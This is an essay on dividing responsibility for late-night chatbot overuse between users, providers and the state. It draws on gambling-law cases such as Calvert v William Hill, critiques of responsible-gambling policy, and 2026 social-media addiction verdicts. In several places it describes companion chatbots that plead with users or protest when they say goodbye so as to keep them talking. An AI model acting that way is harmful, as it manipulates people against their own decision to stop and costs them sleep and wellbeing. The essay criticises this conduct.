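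A user and a provider can be responsible in different senses. Suppose Ruth sets her provider's hard limit for 11:00, and a fault lets her back in at 11:30. She causes her late night by typing, but the provider had a duty to keep the chat closed. Whether it owes her anything for the bad morning that follows is a separate question, which English judges have answered in a very similar case about a gambler.

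Arguments about chatbots often shift between two meanings of "responsibility", causing a harm and having a duty to act. "Nobody made her stay up" is a claim about what caused a user to stay up, and it doesn't settle who had a duty to her. Similarly, a lifeguard has a duty to rescue a swimmer even if she caused her own danger by ignoring a red flag.

### Four grounds for assigning the duty

One ground for assigning responsibility is causation, since people should generally fix the problems they cause. Ruth and her provider both cause the late night, because she keeps asking and the chatbot keeps answering, perhaps ending each reply with a question. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free and deliberate act usually breaks the chain of causes leading back to anyone else, so a provider could say that Ruth alone is responsible because she chose to keep going.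 That defence works for a chatbot that only answers what she asks. It is much weaker for a companion app that pleads with her when she says goodbye, because the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues showed that such replies keep people longer. Causation is therefore a reason to hold the provider responsible for particular features, and mostly the user for the rest.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different ground in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that person then has a reason to do so. Some invented figures show how this applies to chatbots. Say that 100,000 of a provider's 10 million users want a firm limit at night. Working alone, each of them needs an hour to block the chatbot on a phone, a laptop and a browser, and an hour of their time is worth $15:

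100,000 × $15 = $1.5 million

If the provider builds a lock once for $300,000, each user needs only two minutes (50 cents) to enter a bedtime:

$300,000 + 100,000 × $0.50 = $350,000

If the provider instead picks one bedtime for everybody, the other 9.9 million users have to put up with it or get it removed. At a dollar each, this is by far the most expensive option:

$300,000 + 9.9 million × $1 = $10.2 million

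So neither side is the cheapest avoider of the whole problem, because the provider can more easily build a lock while the user can more easily choose the hour. Calabresi came close to this point in a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, where they asked who is best placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it and then act on the answer. Ruth is better placed to weigh the costs of her chatbot use, but her provider is better placed to act on the answer.

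People also say that whoever profits from an activity should bear its burdens. This argument is much stronger against a companion app that sells adverts or charges by use than against a provider that charges a flat fee. The flat-fee provider loses a little money on each of Ruth's late nights, and Ruth gets something out of them too. Profit is perhaps more useful as a reason for distrust, because a company that earns more when a limit fails shouldn't be the only one checking whether it works.

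The remaining ground for assigning responsibility is knowledge of the person's aims. A provider may know that Ruth sent 140 messages after eleven, but only she knows that she starts work at seven, that she had meant to sleep, and whether the talk about her sister was worth it. For an adult, this ground clearly favors giving the responsibility to the user. For a fourteen-year-old, no one person may know enough, since she may not know what she will care about at twenty and her parents may not know what she asks the chatbot.

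These grounds conflict only if one party has to carry all the responsibility. Knowledge is a reason to let Ruth choose the limit, and cost is a reason to make her provider build it. Causation and profit are reasons to stop the provider from working against it. Gambling policy shows what can happen when one party carries nearly all the responsibility.

### The argument over "responsible gambling"

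In 2004 the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published *A Science-Based Framework for Responsible Gambling*, better known as the Reno model. They held that the decision to gamble belongs to the individual, and that people can make it properly only if they have the chance to be informed. The industry should therefore give accurate information and avoid misleading anyone. They didn't deny that gambling can do serious harm, but they thought most people could gamble at safe levels. They wanted governments, operators, health services and researchers to work together and test their measures scientifically.

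The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic offer adults resemble this approach. The user gets a break prompt or a page of usage figures, and then decides whether to continue.

Linda Hancock and Garry Smith argued in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV* (2017) that the model had given governments and operators a respectable reason not to change a harmful product, while making gamblers carry the burden of staying safe. They wanted operators to have a duty of care, with proper consumer protection. In *Moving on from responsible gambling* (2020), Charles Livingstone and Angela Rintoul argued that calling safe gambling "responsible" implies that people who get into trouble have been irresponsible, and that people who feel ashamed are slower to ask for help. They wanted policy to concentrate on preventing harm, including by changing the products.

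A 2017 reply from the Reno model's creators argued that it was compatible with public-health measures. That is a fair reading of the model, since it doesn't forbid governments from regulating slot machines. But the critics mostly object to how governments and companies have used it, and the model made that use easy, because an operator that has put up leaflets and warnings can say it has done its share.

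Telling Ruth what time it is also does little for her, because she already knows. In gambling trials, prompts similarly got many more people to set limits but didn't clearly reduce their losses. The critics' case is weaker when they conclude from this that everybody should be limited, at least when applied to chatbots. A health department can't tell from outside which of Ruth's late chats weren't worth the lost sleep, so the Reno model still seems right about who should make that judgement.

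### Do personal limits distract from changing the product?

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made a broader version of the critics' complaint in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). "I-frame" policies try to help individuals behave better within the existing system, while "s-frame" policies change the system through rules, taxes or prices. Chater and Loewenstein had both worked on i-frame policies, and they concluded that their field had taken the wrong approach. They argued that these policies usually had small effects and, worse, drew attention that weakened support for the bigger changes. They also argued that companies had noticed this, and one of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint".

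TikTok's 60-minute prompt fits this description well, since it barely reduced teenagers' use and the company judged it partly by its effect on public trust.

The claim about weakened support has some experimental backing. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also support a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

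That last result suggests a reply. If false hope does the damage, a government can keep the measure and publish what it achieves. The effect may also be uncommon. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found in *Moderating spillover* (2021) that getting people to focus on their own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. The history of smoking policy is also reassuring, because many countries paid for helplines and printed warnings on packets while they raised taxes and banned smoking in pubs.

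Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on chatbots. Researchers could easily do it by showing half of a sample a description of break reminders, then asking everyone whether they support a ban on replies that plead with users to stay. Until someone does, the argument is a good reason to be suspicious when a company offers reminders *instead of* changing its product, but a poor reason to refuse Ruth a lock she has asked for. Some measures don't fit either frame. A law that makes every provider offer a firm limit changes the system by giving individuals more control.

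### What a bookmaker owed a gambler who asked to be stopped

The English case of *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* shows how a limit can fail when it depends only on a company's promise. Graham Calvert, a compulsive gambler, began betting by telephone with the bookmaker William Hill in May 2006. In June he asked the company to exclude him from telephone betting for six months, and it agreed (New Law Journal, *Law reports*, 2009). But its internal systems failed, it went on taking his bets, and he lost about £2 million in the second half of the year.

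Calvert argued for two duties. The wider one was to protect customers whom William Hill knew to be problem gamblers. The High Court rejected this in March 2008. The judge accepted that "exceptional circumstances" can create a duty to protect people from harming themselves, such as when someone has taken control of a vulnerable person or accepted some responsibility for their care. But William Hill had not accepted responsibility for all its problem gamblers just by writing a policy on social responsibility.

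The bookmaker had a narrower duty because it had agreed to shut Calvert out. It had to take reasonable care to do so, and it failed. Calvert still won no damages because, according to Olswang's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, the judge found that he was a pathological gambler who would have been ruined anyway.

The Court of Appeal agreed in December. William Hill had a duty to stop Calvert from placing telephone bets with it, but it had never undertaken to stop him from gambling altogether. According to Inner Temple Library's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), the court couldn't ignore that he would probably have placed ruinous bets elsewhere. Damages are meant to put a person where they would have been if the other side had done its duty, so there is no loss to compensate if Calvert would have lost £2 million either way.

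In Hart's terms, Calvert caused his losses, William Hill had a duty to block some of them, and William Hill didn't have to pay.

It is easy to see what the same reasoning would do to Ruth's claim over the faulty lock. Her provider could say that she would have opened another chatbot at half past eleven, and it would quite possibly be right. The easier it is to switch, the less any one provider has to fear from breaking its promise. (She would also struggle to put a price on one bad morning.)

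The ruling also gives companies an awkward incentive to offer reminders rather than hard limits, because promising a hard limit creates a duty and offering a reminder commits them to almost nothing. Anthropic says plainly that its quiet hours are not a hard lock. There is no sign that fear of lawsuits explains this, though the wording is consistent with legal caution.

*Calvert* is still good law in England. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed a claim by Lee Gibson, a property millionaire who had lost more than £1.4 million with the betting company Betfair over ten years, according to New Law Journal's *Test case on duty of care owed to problem gamblers* (2025). The court found that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that Gibson was a problem gambler, which the law firm CMS describes as fatal to his claim. Another firm, Clifford Chance (2025), advises operators that they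 owe customers no general duty of care but have to intervene when they know, or should know, about problem gambling.

A rule based on knowledge makes sense because it is hard to blame someone for not helping with a problem they couldn't see. But it also gives companies a reason not to look. The words "should know" are meant to prevent that, though a court would still have to decide how hard the company ought to have looked. Under such a rule, a court might well ask Anthropic why it hadn't tracked how long people spend with Claude.

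### The 2026 trials over addictive design

American plaintiffs have argued instead that social media companies designed their products to be addictive. They say the companies are responsible for that design, whether or not they made any promise to a particular user.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to a 20-year-old woman, as Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta liable for $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube for $900,000, according to *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*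 (Mealey's, 2026). It assigned 70% of the responsibility for the damages to Meta and 30% to YouTube, which left none for the plaintiff or her family.

Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. That may be true, but a "substantial factor" doesn't have to be the only one.

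Mealey's describes the suit as one about failing to warn users of the risks. A supporter of the Reno model could accept liability for that, since the model makes the industry responsible for informing people. A finding of negligent design goes further, because a company can't fix a bad design by warning users about it.

It is too early to treat the verdict as settled law. A judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), but both companies had appealed by mid-July. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial, with two more teenagers, began in late October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with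 both, Meta settled with one just before the trial and the other just after jury selection began, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The March verdict therefore remained the only one in that series. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and fear of an angry jury, and thousands of cases are still waiting.

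(Meta has also lost two large cases in New Mexico, but those concerned child predators, privacy and hate speech.)

The states may have changed more than the jury did. On 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle with nearly all of them for up to about $17 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Facebook and Instagram will limit under-18s to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. An independent auditor will check compliance. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. That clause is sensible, because a company that tightens its limits alone mostly sends its users to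 competitors.

The settlement's daily limit matches the one California will apply to companion chatbots, but California's law has no night block. The states also obtained through the settlement what Virginia has so far failed to enforce by law. According to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), some observers object that a court would have struck down the same terms in a law.

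Critics of the deal sound much like critics of the Reno model. In ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, compared the time limit to two hours of cigarettes a day. He wants the company to change what it recommends to teenagers, who may still crave more when they reach the limit. Josh Golin of the campaign group Fairplay thought the deal relied too much on tools for parents.

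The deal does little for adults. Meta said that people over 18 can adopt versions of some controls, such as daily reminders, but can't opt into the full teenage settings. Meta will therefore run a night block that fifteen-year-olds can't lift, but won't offer it to adults who want it. Meta will already have built the block, so development cost is a weak reason to withhold it from adults.

We can't infer much from this about Ruth's chances in court. The plaintiffs in the second trial said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine, and blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. An ordinary chatbot, by contrast, waits for its user to type. A teenager whose companion app begged her not to leave would have a case more like theirs.

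### Dividing the responsibility

The four grounds and the court cases fit an arrangement in which no single party carries everything.

| Task | Who has the duty | Who answers if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adult's limit, and how firm it is | The user | The user, who loses the sleep |
| Offering limits, including firm ones | The provider | The provider, to a regulator |
| Making a chosen limit hold | The provider | The provider, by a fixed payment to the user |
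| Not undermining the limit | The provider | The provider, to a regulator or in court |
| Setting default limits for minors | The state, with room for parents to change them | The provider if it doesn't apply them; lawmakers if they are badly chosen |

The state has to require companies to offer limits, because under *Calvert* a company that promises nothing faces very little legal risk. An adult should be able to choose a reminder, a ten-minute wait or a lock until morning, or to refuse all three.

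A limit holds if it works on every device where the user logs in, and if she can't loosen it on the spot unless she chose a version that allows this. The provider could be held to a standard of reasonable care, as William Hill was, so that it isn't liable for every brief fault. The payment should be a fixed sum, because under the reasoning in *Calvert* a user who could have switched to another chatbot may have no loss to prove. California's SB 243 already sets a minimum payment of this kind, though only for people who have been injured.

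The duty not to undermine a limit means a provider shouldn't send Ruth a notification at midnight, have a character protest when she leaves, or quietly remove the shortest settings from the menu, as Instagram did. Regulators would need an auditor's help to catch some of these practices.

This arrangement asks more of the provider than the Reno model does. Under the Reno model, an operator has largely done its job once the customer is informed, whereas here the provider also has to answer for whether the limit works and for how its product behaves when the user tries to stop. A public-health critic could object that this is still the Reno model with a more effective limit, since adults have to look after themselves, and that is partly true. A libertarian might object that nobody should have to build a limit for Ruth when she could ask a flatmate to hold a password, but the flatmate can't close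 an account on every device.

### The user who never sets a limit

Suppose Daniel, who is 34, uses a chatbot until 3 a.m. most nights. His provider offers every limit in the table, but he has never set one. Whether this arrangement has failed depends on why he hasn't set one.

Daniel may simply like his evenings. If he works from noon and sleeps until eleven, nothing has gone wrong, and a cap would take away something he values.

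He may instead be like the naive Ruth and see no need for a lock. The provider should therefore ask him whether he wants one when he signs up and every six months after that, as Britain requires of gambling companies. When it asks, it should also show him his record of late-night use. Judging by the Finnish gambling trial, this will lead some people to set a lock, but many still won't. An adult who keeps saying no will go on losing sleep, which is a real drawback of leaving the choice to him.

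If Daniel writes one night that he has lost his job because he can't stop using the chatbot, he has told the provider something no detector could reliably infer, so it would be reasonable to expect the chatbot to offer him a limit immediately and help him set it up if he agrees. If he seems delusional or suicidal, there is a case for a temporary pause or for directing him to help, whatever he chose in the settings.

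The duty not to undermine a person's attempt to stop shouldn't depend on the settings either. Daniel may have no limit set, but when he types "good night" at one in the morning he has made a decision, and a companion chatbot that tries to keep him talking is interfering with it. If that keeps him up until three, the provider should be held responsible. If the chatbot simply says good night back and he then starts a new conversation, he answers only to himself, though his employer and anyone who lives with him may also bear some of the consequences.
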